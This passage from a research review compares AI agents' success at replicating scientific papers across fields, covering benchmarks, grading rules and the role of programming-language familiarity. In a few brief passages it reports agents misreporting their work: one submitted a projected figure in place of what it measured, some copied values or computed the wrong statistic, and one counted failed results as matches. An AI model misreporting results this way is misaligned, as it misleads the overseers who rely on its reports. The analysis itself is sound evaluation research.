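| Unnamed, Kohler and colleagues | Social science | Apr 2026 | GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 43% of coefficients within 2% | No | Yes | – | Code known to reproduce results |
| ReplicationBench, Ye and colleagues | Astrophysics | Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simple scaffold | 22% of tasks, averaged by paper | No | Yes | 6 h; 4 cores, one GPU | Authors helped |
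| PRBench, Qiu and colleagues | Physics | Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 34% of rubric credit | No | No | Up to 6 h | Computation of a few hours at most |
| *PaperBenchX* | Engineering and sciences | Oct 2026 | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 59.1% of rubric credit; 14.0% of tasks complete | No | No | 4 to 72 h; specialist simulators | An expert's solution ran twice |

The similar scores on PaperBench (21%) and ReplicationBench (22%) are weak evidence that ML and astrophysics papers are about equally difficult, because the tests differed in several ways. The scores come from two Claude models almost a year apart, and the benchmarks' original tests have no model in common. The PaperBench agents had twice as much time and could read the published results, which were masked in ReplicationBench. However, the ReplicationBench agents had their data already on the machine.

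The scoring differs even more, because ReplicationBench grades only the final numbers, while PaperBench also rewards code that looks right. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on a version of PaperBench that grades only the code and 24.4% on the full benchmark. o3's nearly correct comparison of radio receiver models got no credit on ReplicationBench, but it could have earned partial credit under PaperBench's rules.

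A newer result would also change the comparison. GPT-5.4 in Codex later scored 60.7% on a 90-task version of ReplicationBench, but this doesn't mean that astrophysics papers are three times as easy as ML papers.

### What the percentages count

Converting one kind of score into another is harder than it looks. A task-level score predicts the paper-level score only if an agent's errors are independent of each other. In the test by Alizadeh and colleagues, which has about 4.1 questions per paper, Claude Code's task-level score of 93.4% predicts

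0.934^4.1 ≈ 0.76,

or about 76% of papers completely right. The observed figure was 78.0%, so Claude Code's mistakes were spread over the papers roughly as chance would spread them.

Codex answered 62.1% of the questions correctly. If its errors had been independent of one another, it would have got about 14% of papers completely right, but it got 35.8%. Its errors must therefore have clustered in certain papers. Differences in the number of questions per paper can't explain the gap, because papers have between two and seven questions, and even the most favourable mix within that range would raise the expected share only to about 24%.

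Errors would be expected to cluster somewhat by paper, because a missing package can stop the analysis for every question about a paper. But Codex's errors also clustered when the code ran. In those cases it answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. If errors were independent, it would have answered every question correctly for about 32% of papers, but the actual figure was 49.2%. This is probably partly because a single mistake early in a script can make several answers wrong. If errors cluster more in one field than in another, the two fields can have the same task-level score but very different paper-level scores.

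An average partial score leaves out even more. On *PaperBenchX*, GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 59% but a full rate of only 14%. Its 13 full reproductions each scored between 90% and 100%, so the other 80 tasks must have averaged between 52% and 54%. A different agent could have the same partial score by finishing most tasks and scoring zero on the rest. A partial score of 59% is compatible with any full rate from zero to about 65%.

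Even the number of tasks in a paper can be uncertain. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), agents replicated each of four papers three times and drew up their own lists of results to reproduce. The same result could be one target in one run and several in another, so the study groups targets by paper before comparing runs. Benchmarks with fixed task lists avoid this problem within a field, but their creators still decide how finely to divide each paper. A finer division gives more credit for the easy steps.

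### How hard the tasks are for people

If experts in each field had attempted their own field's tasks under similar conditions, their scores would provide a common scale. PaperBench has a human score, but it covers only a small part of the benchmark. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in ML and collected three attempts at each of four papers. The often-quoted human score of 41.4% is the average, over three of those papers, of the best attempt at each after 48 hours of work. They left out the fourth paper because human work on it ended after 24 hours.

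On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6%. In a summary for the ICML website, Starace and colleagues round the two figures to 41% and 27% without mentioning the subset, and Alizadeh and colleagues repeat the rounded figures without mentioning it either. Readers could easily mistake them for results on all 20 papers. But the subset does not seem unusually easy or hard, since o1 scored 26.0% on the full set when it had 36 hours.

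The comparison favours the people. It uses their best attempt but o1's average, they worked on the papers they felt most confident about, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The 41% is still a useful warning about the scale, because experts were far from finished after 48 hours. Full marks may not be realistic, since the original authors' code is often incomplete or contains bugs.

Nobody has reported a human score for ReplicationBench, but the difficulty ratings that Ye and colleagues collected can be converted into rough working times. If the lowest rating, 1, means five minutes, the highest, 9, means three 40-hour weeks, and each step multiplies the time by the same factor (about 2.5), then the average rating of 4.1 corresponds to nearly an hour and a half. All the tasks for an average paper would take about 48 hours, but the eight hardest of the 111 tasks would account for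 about 70% of the total time across all papers. Almost two thirds of the tasks are rated 4 or lower, so an agent could score well on ReplicationBench without doing anything that would take an astronomer a full day.

These estimates are too rough to rank the fields, and an estimate that finishing a paper takes 48 hours is different from a measurement that 48 hours of work earned 41%. Nadgir and colleagues timed people on both ML and social science papers but considered their sample too small to look for differences between fields.

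### Rerunning: little sign of an advantage for machine learning

The best comparisons keep the model, scaffold and task format the same and change only the field. Wang and colleagues made one such comparison when they also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 45 hard tasks in the original CORE-Bench. It solved 9 of the 18 computer science tasks, 10 of the 13 in medicine and 9 of the 14 in social science. Computer science had the lowest success rate of the three fields, although it had the highest in 2024.

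The difference is well within what chance could produce. Sonnet 4.5 solved 50% of the computer science tasks and 70% of the others, and the standard error of that 20-point gap is

√(0.50 × 0.50/18 + 0.70 × 0.30/27) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 points. Many of the original tasks were also faulty, and computer science is a broader category than ML. The small study by Nadgir and colleagues, in which people and agents matched the published result for eight of ten ML papers and all ten social science papers, leans the same way but is just as weak. Neither comparison gives any sign that ML papers are easier to rerun.

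ReproBridge-Bench and SocSci-Repro-Bench offer a larger but less well-matched comparison. Opus 5 scored 89.2% on the ML tasks, and the older Opus 4.6 scored 93.4% in social science. Most of the apparent difference in difficulty comes from Wang and colleagues' audit of how the agents obtained their numbers on the ML tasks. In the first of three evaluations, Opus 5 submitted an acceptable number for 961 of the 1,029 tasks, and the auditor, OpenAI's Codex, rejected 43 of those numbers for reasons such as copying a value or computing the wrong statistic. Without those rejections, Opus 5 would have scored 93.4%, the same as Opus 4.6 in social science. ML may still be slightly harder, because it took a newer model to reach that score.

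Both benchmarks leave out papers that might have shown a difference in difficulty between the fields. Wang and colleagues started with 50 randomly chosen ICML papers that had code and were not purely theoretical, then dropped 14 because materials were missing or the experiments needed too much computing power or depended on closed models. Five people, helped by coding agents, then tried to reproduce 1,463 measurements from the remaining papers. They matched the published value for 70% of the measurements, and only those became tasks. *RECLAIM* (2026), another benchmark for the claims of ML papers, objects to this kind of selection, much as Alizadeh and colleagues objected to the selection in CORE-Bench.

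Among papers whose results somebody has already reproduced, agents find ML papers about as easy to rerun as papers from other fields. We can be moderately confident that there is no large difference, because several comparisons with different weaknesses agree. The evidence that ML is slightly harder is weak. We don't yet know whether ML is easier or harder for agents when nobody has checked the papers.

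### Random variation and training cost

ML papers could be harder to rerun because training a neural network usually involves chance, for example in the network's starting values. Wang and colleagues describe an agent's measurement *Y* as

*Y* = μ + *D* + ε,

where μ is the average result of doing the experiment correctly, *D* is the shift caused by departing from the correct procedure, and ε is random variation. A careful agent can reduce *D* but cannot remove ε. In 328 of the 1,029 tasks, the results of the five people spanned more than 10% of the published value. If a grader demanded an exact match on such a task, an agent could do everything right and still fail.

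To prevent this, Wang and colleagues accept any result within about three standard deviations of the human average, and always allow at least 1% on either side. On tasks with a lot of variation, this range can make success too easy. In one task, an agent had to measure how long a pass through the training data takes. It measured 32.5 seconds but reported 206, its projection for the full dataset. Both numbers were inside the accepted range, so only the audit caught the substitution.

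Narrowing the range to about 1.7 standard deviations lowered Opus 5's score from 89% to 82% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 68% to 48%. Score changes this large from a single grading rule could easily outweigh a real difference between fields. This problem hardly arises in SocSci-Repro-Bench, which leaves out results that vary between runs.

The computing power needed for training is a more practical obstacle. Wang and colleagues provided eight H100 GPUs and 24 hours per paper, far more than the single GPU and six hours in ReplicationBench, but still had to exclude four of the 50 ICML papers because of their computing requirements. About 39% of the tasks they kept only evaluate a model or method and do not require the full training procedure. Benchmarks with tighter limits probably leave out even more of the compute-intensive ML research, so their scores are little evidence of how well agents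 can do it.

However, computing power did not limit agents on PaperBench in 2025. Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours for the final rerun of each submission, but the agents' scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes. Most models stopped early, either because they wrongly treated the work as finished or because they met a problem they could not solve. Agents working on astrophysics papers gave up early in much the same way.

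Much of the remaining difficulty with ML code comes from incomplete or faulty releases. One paper's code labelled all 10,000 validation images as the same class. The code still ran, but it gave an error measure of 8.9 instead of the reported 2.3. Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 repair each paper's code and add installation instructions, launch scripts and a guide. When new agents started from these materials, all four models scored between 91% and 95%, and the gap between the best and worst shrank from 22 points to four. The weaker models could evidently run ML experiments once another agent had worked out the details. Missing instructions and broken scripts are also common in social science, so this obstacle isn't specific to ML.

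### Reimplementation: no reliable ranking

None of the benchmarks in the table has the same agent reimplement both ML and non-ML papers under the same rules. *NatureBench* tests the same ten agents across six scientific domains, and they matched the published performance on 18% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. But it hides the original method from the agents and has no category for conventional ML research, so it can't show where ML would fall in that range.

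In SA-Bench, the average scores for the five ML subfields differ by only 0.03, compared with 0.22 between the best and worst combinations of model and scaffold. Hu and colleagues also found that agents were best at copying single values, such as a learning rate, and worst at setting up the experiments, which can involve several datasets, metrics and rival methods. This is one reason ML papers might be hard to reimplement in full, since they often compare a new method with many older ones, and each comparison is another component to build. A physics paper with a single long simulation may have fewer components, but an error in any of them can ruin the result.

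*PaperBenchX* is the closest counterpart to PaperBench outside ML. The best score is 21% on PaperBench and 59% on PaperBenchX. This doesn't show that ML papers are harder, because newer models and shorter tasks could account for the whole difference. The PaperBenchX test came about a year and a half later, and its tasks have a median of 38 requirements, compared with an average of 416 per paper in PaperBench.

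Access to the original code also seems to affect scores more than the field does. Opus 5 got 89% of the ML measurements right when it had the code, but its partial score was 53% on PaperBenchX, where it had to write its own. Those two tests also differ in field, but even within social science, Opus 4.6 did much worse without the original scripts.

We therefore don't know whether ML papers are easier or harder to reimplement, and any ranking based on the published averages deserves very little confidence. The results do count against the idea that agents have largely mastered ML reimplementation while other fields remain out of reach. In 2026, Sonnet 4.6 still earned less than a third of the available points on SA-Bench. Later that year, the ten agents on PaperBenchX averaged 84% in computational materials science, although on only about five papers. Researchers could find out which is harder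 by cutting each PaperBench paper down to one key experiment, then running the same agents on those experiments and on PaperBenchX, with the same judge.

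## How familiarity with Python and machine learning methods affects results

Nearly all ML research uses Python, so even if agents do clearly better on ML papers, the reason might be their familiarity with Python rather than their ability to do ML research. Agents can also be familiar with the methods or with the paper itself, and each kind of familiarity needs its own test.

| Kind of familiarity | Example | Test that isolates it |
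|---|---|---|
| A programming language and its packages | The agent has seen far more Python than Stata | Set the same task in several languages, or with a common and a rare library |
| A family of methods | The agent has seen many neural network classifiers but few nuclear structure calculations | Keep the language, data and difficulty the same and change only the method |
| A particular paper | The agent has seen the paper, its code or its results | Compare papers from before and after the training cutoff, or alter the data so that the published answer is wrong |

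Scores on whole papers combine the effects of an agent's familiarity with the programming language, the methods and the paper itself. Memorisation checks in social science and astrophysics found no sign that agents owed most of their scores to recalling particular papers, so the effects of language and methods are the larger open questions.

### How language alone can create a gap between fields

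Suppose agents solve 80% of Python tasks and 40% of R tasks in every field, so the subject makes no difference. A field where 90% of the tasks use Python and the rest use R would score

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%,

while a field with only 20% Python would score

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%.

The 28-point gap between the two averages comes from the mix of programming languages. The fields' shares of Python tasks differ by 70 points, and agents' success rates differ by 40 points between the languages (0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28). The gap would disappear if the benchmark reported scores for each language separately. Without those scores, a reader might conclude that the second field's research is much harder for agents.

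Real differences between languages can be much smaller than 40 points, or can favor R. In the test by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code answered 100% of the Python tasks and 91.9% of the R tasks correctly. With the same two mixes of languages, this would create a gap of less than six points between the fields. Codex did better on R than on Python, so for Codex the field with more Python would score about 20 points lower. On CORE-Bench, R lowered agents' scores substantially in 2024 but hardly affected the best agents' scores in 2026.

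These figures compare different papers in each language, so they also reflect how hard the papers were to replicate. A cleaner comparison uses the same task in each language.

### The same problem in several languages

Most tests of this kind use short programming problems, which are much easier to repeat across languages than a whole replication. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on the same contest problems in 12 programming languages. The models could not run their programs, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the models solved in each of five languages.

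| Model | Python | Java | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3 | 36.7 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 27.0 |

Qwen3-235B scored three points higher than GPT-OSS-120B in Python but 23 points lower in Rust, so testing only in Python would have produced a different winner. Models do not always do much worse outside Python. GPT-OSS-120B scored more than five points below its Python result in only two of the other 11 languages. Both models date from 2025, and the languages tested did not include R or Stata.

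*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem* (2026) includes R, which it classes as low-resource because models have seen much less of it than of Python or Java. In several cases, the four models it covers did about as well in low-resource languages as in common ones. Their results were radically different in Gleam and MoonBit, which have almost no training data. A language can therefore be less common than Python without being difficult for a model, which is some evidence that R's syntax is not a major obstacle for agents. However, short exercises do not test the specialised packages that social scientists use.

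The programming language matters even less for agents that can run and correct their code. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) tested five models on 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agents could see all the tests and had up to 40 turns or ten minutes per problem. Accuracy differed little between languages, except that Gemma 4, a small open model, did much worse in OCaml.

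On the same problem, agents produced 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python. Gemma struggled mostly with OCaml's rules rather than the problems themselves, since 92% of its failed versions did not compile. On one problem, it got stuck 14 times without changing its algorithm, then passed every test once it found the error in its OCaml.

Familiarity probably explains much of the extra token use in languages other than Python, but not all of it. A large public collection of code that Wu and colleagues cite has about 200 GB each of Python and Java, 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml. Yet the model GLM-5.2 used 34% more tokens in Java than in Python, so some languages may take more work regardless of familiarity.

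In a replication benchmark, an agent that could finish an analysis in either language may score lower in the one that takes more time or money because it reaches a limit before finishing, much as CORE-Agent reached its spending limit while looking for an old version of a library. More generous limits should shrink a gap of this kind, but a gap in ability should remain.

The evidence from larger software projects is harder to interpret. In *LoLBench* (2026), 28 agents added features to large programs and passed an average of 48.5% of the tests for new features in C and C++, 31.7% in Python and 6.0% in Java. The tasks differ between languages, so the projects may account for much of the difference. Still, lack of exposure probably doesn't explain the low Java score, since Java is one of the most common languages in public code.

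### When the language is almost unknown

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents in four programming languages invented as puzzles or jokes. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single character. In each language, agents had to solve 80 short problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, and could test their programs before submitting them. Models easily solve the same problems in Python.

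The table compares the average score across the four languages with the score on SWE-bench Verified, a common test in which agents fix real bugs in Python projects.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Four unfamiliar languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
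| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The six agents scored within seven points of each other on the Python projects, but their scores in the unfamiliar languages spanned 88 points. The two strongest agents often avoided writing code in the unfamiliar language directly. For one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program itself, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate a much longer Brainfuck program, which passed every test. When the researchers banned generating code this way, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

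Python was not essential, because both agents did nearly as well when they had to generate the code with JavaScript, though Opus 4.6 did somewhat worse with Rust. Describing the technique to weaker agents hardly helped them. Giving them a small library of Python helper code raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Haiku 4.5.

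Familiarity and general skill are therefore hard to separate as explanations. A skilled agent can turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, so it needs less prior exposure. If this carries over to research, unusual software should hurt weak agents much more than strong ones. The results in materials science fit this prediction. Zhang, Felix and colleagues examined agents' workflow failures and found that none came from misusing the simulation software.

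The comparison with scientific software is limited because Brainfuck's rules fit on a page and a wrong program usually gives visibly wrong output, unlike a badly set up antenna simulation.

### Statistical packages and rare libraries

The choice of programming language can also change which answer looks correct. *Fisher-R1* (2026), a project to train agents for statistical testing, uses R because R's packages for many methods are more complete than Python's and are the standard in economics and biostatistics. Python's packages often have different defaults, such as how they correct for the number of parameters in a model.

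In a regression with *n* observations and *k* parameters, one program may divide the sum of squared errors by *n* − *k* and another by *n*. The standard errors then differ by a factor of

√[*n*/(*n* − *k*)].

With 50 observations and five parameters, this factor is about 1.054. An agent could do the right analysis in Python and still miss the published standard error by 5%, more than the 2% that Kohler and colleagues allow for their top grade. An agent can lose marks on a social science paper in this way even if it knows both Python and the statistics well, but it would not have this problem with an ML paper whose analysis was done in Python.

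Nguyen and colleagues compared programming languages on whole replications of social science claims. In one condition, agents had to run the human team's code in its original language. In the other, they first had to translate any non-Python code into Python. The verdict score measures accuracy, giving equal weight to claims that passed and claims that did not.

| Model | Execution, original language | Execution, Python | Verdict, original language | Verdict, Python |
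|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78 | 94 | 75 | 84 |
| o3 | 69 | 95 | 56 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 74 | 45 | 60 |

Python helped all three models, but this may not be because they were more familiar with it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the better execution scores to having fewer languages and packages to install, which could help an agent however well it knew R. GPT-5's score for interpreting its results fell from 91 to 78 with Python, although o3's rose. The researchers also warn that errors in translating code into Python can change the numbers. The sample is small, with no more than 39 claims.

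Researchers can separate knowledge of a package from knowledge of its language by staying within Python and changing only the library. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) does this with two libraries that first came out in 2024 and are largely absent from models' training data. Scientific libraries may pose a similar problem. In *Agent-based code generation for the Gammapy framework*, Kostunin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2025) built an agent for one astronomy library because such libraries often lack documentation and examples and keep changing. This gives reason to expect that agents do worse with these libraries, but it doesn't show that they do. A direct test would have agents do the same astronomical analysis with a popular library and with a new one.

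### Familiar methods in NatureBench

The evidence about methods is more limited. The most detailed comes from *NatureBench*, which researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University released in June 2026. In each of its 90 tasks, the agent gets only the data and a goal, and has to match the paper's published performance. This does not test replication, because the agent is not given the paper's method. The agent has four hours, usually with one GPU, and can submit solutions repeatedly to see its score.

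If the agent's result is *m* and the published one is *m*\*, the score is

*g* = ±(*m* − *m*\*) / |*m*\*|,

with the sign chosen so that a positive number is an improvement. An agent matches the paper if *g* is at least 0. The best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the published result on 47.8% of the tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%.

The researchers then examined 900 attempts by ten of the agents and classified the methods used. Agents matched the published result in 32.2% of attempts. In 45.5% of these successes, the agent turned the scientific problem into supervised prediction, in which a model learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Another 17.6% of the successes came mainly from tuning and optimisation, and only 8.3% came from an alternative method that the agent reasoned out from the science.

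The selection of tasks made this apparent heavy reliance on familiar ML likely. Starting from about 5,500 papers, the researchers kept only those whose main contribution could be posed as an ML task that a program could score. They excluded papers that used ML only as an aid, along with laboratory work and pure theory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* alone supplied 36 of the 90 tasks. The results therefore cannot show that agents would impose familiar ML methods on an ordinary chemistry or physics problem.

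Supervised prediction was also common among the failures. Agents used it in 41.4% of all attempts, only slightly less than its share of the successes. The two percentages come from different classifications and may not describe the same kind of method. If they do, attempts with supervised prediction succeeded about 35% of the time and other attempts about 30%, so the familiar approach was only slightly more successful.

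Agents did somewhat better when they used the same broad family of methods as the original paper. They matched its result in 37.7% of those attempts, compared with 29.6% when they used a different family. This doesn't measure the effect of familiarity either, because the agents chose their own methods. If a paper used a standard method, the agent was more likely to choose the same one, and the task may also have been easier. Methods would have to be assigned at random to separate the effect of the method from the difficulty of the task.

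The researchers attribute 45.1% of the failures to a wrong choice of method, 24.4% to too little time or computing power, and only 3.1% to misunderstanding the task. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to predict the function of stretches of human DNA. It submitted 258 solutions, starting with counts of short DNA sequences and moving on to small neural networks, and ended 14% below the published result. That result came from a large model that had first been trained on a great deal of DNA. The agent's methods were familiar and too weak, but it could hardly have repeated that training in four hours on one GPU. A failure attributed to the wrong method can therefore be partly due to a shortage of computing power.

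While checking the tasks, the researchers also ran an experiment closer to replication, in which they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to reproduce their methods. It came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks, compared with 41 when it was free to choose its own method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached that level on 21 tasks when following the papers and 29 when choosing its own method. *NatureBench* attributes the drop mainly to the heavier training and more complicated software that the papers' methods required. Unfamiliarity with those methods may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the effects of training and software. At least for these tasks, following the paper was harder than finding another way to a similar score, so an agent's results on NatureBench may overstate how well it could replicate the same papers.

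### Four papers that combine machine learning with physics

If familiar methods help, agents should do well on papers that apply well-known ML methods to another science. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, from July 2026, Hans and Bilionis of Purdue University had Codex with GPT-5.4 replicate four such papers without the original code. Two from 2017 introduce physics-informed neural networks, which learn to both fit data and satisfy a physical equation. One from 2016 introduces SINDy, a method for discovering equations from data, and one from 2023 estimates physical quantities and their uncertainty.

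Each of the 12 runs, three per paper, took between 1.2 and 13 hours. The agent had to produce evidence for every target (a result to reproduce), and all 158 targets were eventually marked as matched. This is far better than any agent did on PRBench, where no agent met the standard for success on any of the physics tasks.

Much of this difference may come from the rules, which let the agent choose the targets and decide what counted as a match. If it stopped early, it was told to continue until it had matched every target. For one paper, it listed eight targets in two runs and 25 in the third. For one of the papers on neural networks, the agent chose the same type of criterion in all three runs for only five of 11 claims.

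Hans and Bilionis also checked 39 numerical results against limits that did not depend on the agent's own criteria, and 37 passed. The agent had counted the two failures as matches. In one of them, its solution of the Schrödinger equation was off by 4.8%, when the limit was 1%. The pass rate is still impressive and harder to dismiss than the 158 matches, but the check covered only claims with a suitable number, and none from the 2023 paper.

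The result shows little about which kind of familiarity helped. Physics-informed neural networks and SINDy are among the best-known methods in this area, and many people have published code for them. The agent may have known the methods in general, or it may have known these particular papers and examples. The study didn't test for memorisation or include papers outside ML for comparison. A more informative version would add recent physics papers of similar length that use no ML, and someone other than the agent would choose the targets.

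### How much of the difference between fields familiarity can explain

For the strongest agents, the programming language probably explains only a small part of the differences between fields. They can run and correct code in many languages, and the best ones now rerun R projects about as reliably as Python ones. Language also cannot explain low scores when agents work mainly in Python, as they did on ReplicationBench, where the best one scored only 22% in 2025. For weaker agents, or under tight limits on time and money, language could still account for a gap of 20 points or more.

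Familiarity with ML is not enough for a high score. SA-Bench consists entirely of ML papers, and its best agent earned less than a third of the available points in 2026. Each paper introduces something new, and an agent that knows the standard components still has to combine them as the authors did.

The size of the benefit from familiar methods is much less certain, and it could be large. Familiar methods may be one reason agents on PaperBenchX did much better on computational materials science than on radio-frequency filters, although the filter tasks were also harder in other ways.

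Researchers could measure the effect of familiarity with a method by using papers that compare a new method with older ones on the same data, as many ML papers do. If an agent reproduces the results for the older methods much more often than those for the new one, the language, the data and the field cannot be the reason. Some of the difference could still come from new methods being more complicated, so researchers would have to compare methods that take experts about equally long to implement. PaperBench's detailed rubrics may already contain enough separate requirements for a first attempt at this comparison.

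## Whether agents that do well in one field do well in others

A field's average score shows how hard its papers are for agents, but not whether the agents that do best there also do best in other fields. Suppose three agents score 80%, 70% and 60% on ML papers and 40%, 30% and 20% on physics papers. Physics is much harder for them, but they rank in the same order, so their ML scores would still identify the best agent for physics. If they instead scored 60%, 70% and 80% on the physics papers, the average scores in the two fields would be equal, but the best agent on ML papers would be the worst on physics papers.

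A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

### The order of agents in different sciences

*NatureBench* allows a comparison between fields because the same 12 agents attempted all 90 of its tasks. However, the agents had to find their own methods instead of replicating the published ones. The table shows how often each agent matched the published result in protein biology (16 tasks) and in cellular omics, the large-scale measurement of molecules in cells (31 tasks). Agents with equal scores share the average of their ranks, and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks.

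| Model | Protein biology | Rank | Cellular omics | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.2% | 1 | 54.8% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | 2 | 54.8% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.8% | 4 | 51.6% | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43.8% | 4 | 51.6% | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 4 | 35.5% | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 37.5% | 7.5 | 35.5% | 7 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.5% | 7.5 | 32.3% | 9 | 2.25 |
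| Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 7.5 | 29.0% | 10.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 7.5 | 29.0% | 10.5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.2% | 10 | 41.9% | 5 | 25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 11 | 35.5% | 7 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 18.8% | 12 | 16.1% | 12 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 71.5. For *n* agents, the usual formula gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × 71.5 / (12 × 143) = 0.75,

and a small correction for the ties lowers this to 0.74. The same four agents lead both fields and the same agent comes last, while the order in the middle changes considerably.

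The correlation between cellular omics and physical modelling is also about 0.75, but between protein biology and biomedical modelling it is only 0.12. The low correlation doesn't establish that biomedical work needs different skills, because the benchmark has just 14 biomedical tasks. The best agent matched five of them and the worst agents one, so a single task can move an agent several places in the ranking. With 12 agents, the 95% range is roughly 0.3 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.74 and −0.5 to 0.65 for the correlation of 0.12, so the two ranges overlap widely.

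The table also includes an older and a newer model from each of four developers, with both models in a pair run on the same scaffold: Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, and MiniMax-M2.7 and M3. In 24 comparisons across six fields, the newer model matched more published results in 16, tied in six and did worse in two, both in biomedical modelling and by one task each. Improvements to a model therefore tend to help in several sciences at once, as one would expect if general research skill matters. The same pattern could also arise if developers gave each new model more training data from every science.

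### Fields that are hard for every agent

*NatureBench* ranks the six fields by difficulty for each of ten agents and compares each agent's ranking with the typical one. The rank correlations range from 0.71 to 1.00, so mostly the same fields are hard for each agent. These correlations do not show whether agents that do well in one field do well in others, because the best agent in one field could still be mediocre in another.

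| Field | Number of tasks | Typical share of tasks matched |
|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% |
| Cellular omics | 31 | 35.5% |
| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9% |

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only six fields to rank and each agent's own results count towards the typical ranking. The easiest field has only five tasks, and ten of the 12 agents matched exactly three of them. The order of the fields may reflect the particular papers as much as the sciences they come from.

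Tasks that combine several sciences seem slightly harder. The ten agents matched the published result on 28.0% of the 15 cross-discipline tasks, compared with 33.1% of the 75 single-discipline ones. *NatureBench* suggests that integrating knowledge from different fields is a distinct challenge. But the gap is less than one task per agent, since 33.1% of 15 is about 5.0 and 28.0% is 4.2. Eight of the ten agents did worse on the cross-discipline tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they all attempted the same 15, and a few unusually difficult papers would lower everyone's score.

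### Leaders in different areas, and the role of the scaffold

*PaperBenchX* tests agents on replication tasks in engineering and the sciences. GPT-6 Astra has the highest partial score in six of the 12 research areas, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 lead in three each, and the other seven agents lead in none. The three leaders are also the top three overall, so the strongest agents did well across quite different simulators.

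Which of the three leads in a particular area is much less informative. Their overall scores are within about one point of one another. An area has about eight tasks on average, each attempted once, so scoring 40 points higher on one task raises an agent's average for the area by five points. GPT-6 Astra also ran in a different scaffold from the Fable models, so an apparent strength in optics, for example, could come from the scaffold.

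Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, propose a way to separate the two. They adapt item response theory, a method for analysing exams, and estimate the chance that an agent completes a task as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ + θₛ − β)),

where θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's contribution and β is the task's difficulty. If the two abilities add up to exactly the difficulty, the chance is 50%. A scaffold that is better by one unit raises it to 73%. Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to results from four coding benchmarks, and it predicted the success of new combinations of model and scaffold better than a simple baseline did.

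This formula is not exactly right, because changing the scaffold can change the order of the models. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 in one scaffold and lost to it in another. A study that correlates scores from two fields should therefore keep each model in the same scaffold for both. NatureBench and PaperBenchX do this, but a comparison of the published results for PaperBench and ReplicationBench would not.

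### Whether one general factor explains most scores

Researchers have studied the same question with many more benchmarks, mostly short questions and programming tasks rather than replications. They often use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If one sum captures nearly all of the variation, a model's value for that sum predicts most of its scores. Psychologists call the equivalent measure for people *g*, or general intelligence.

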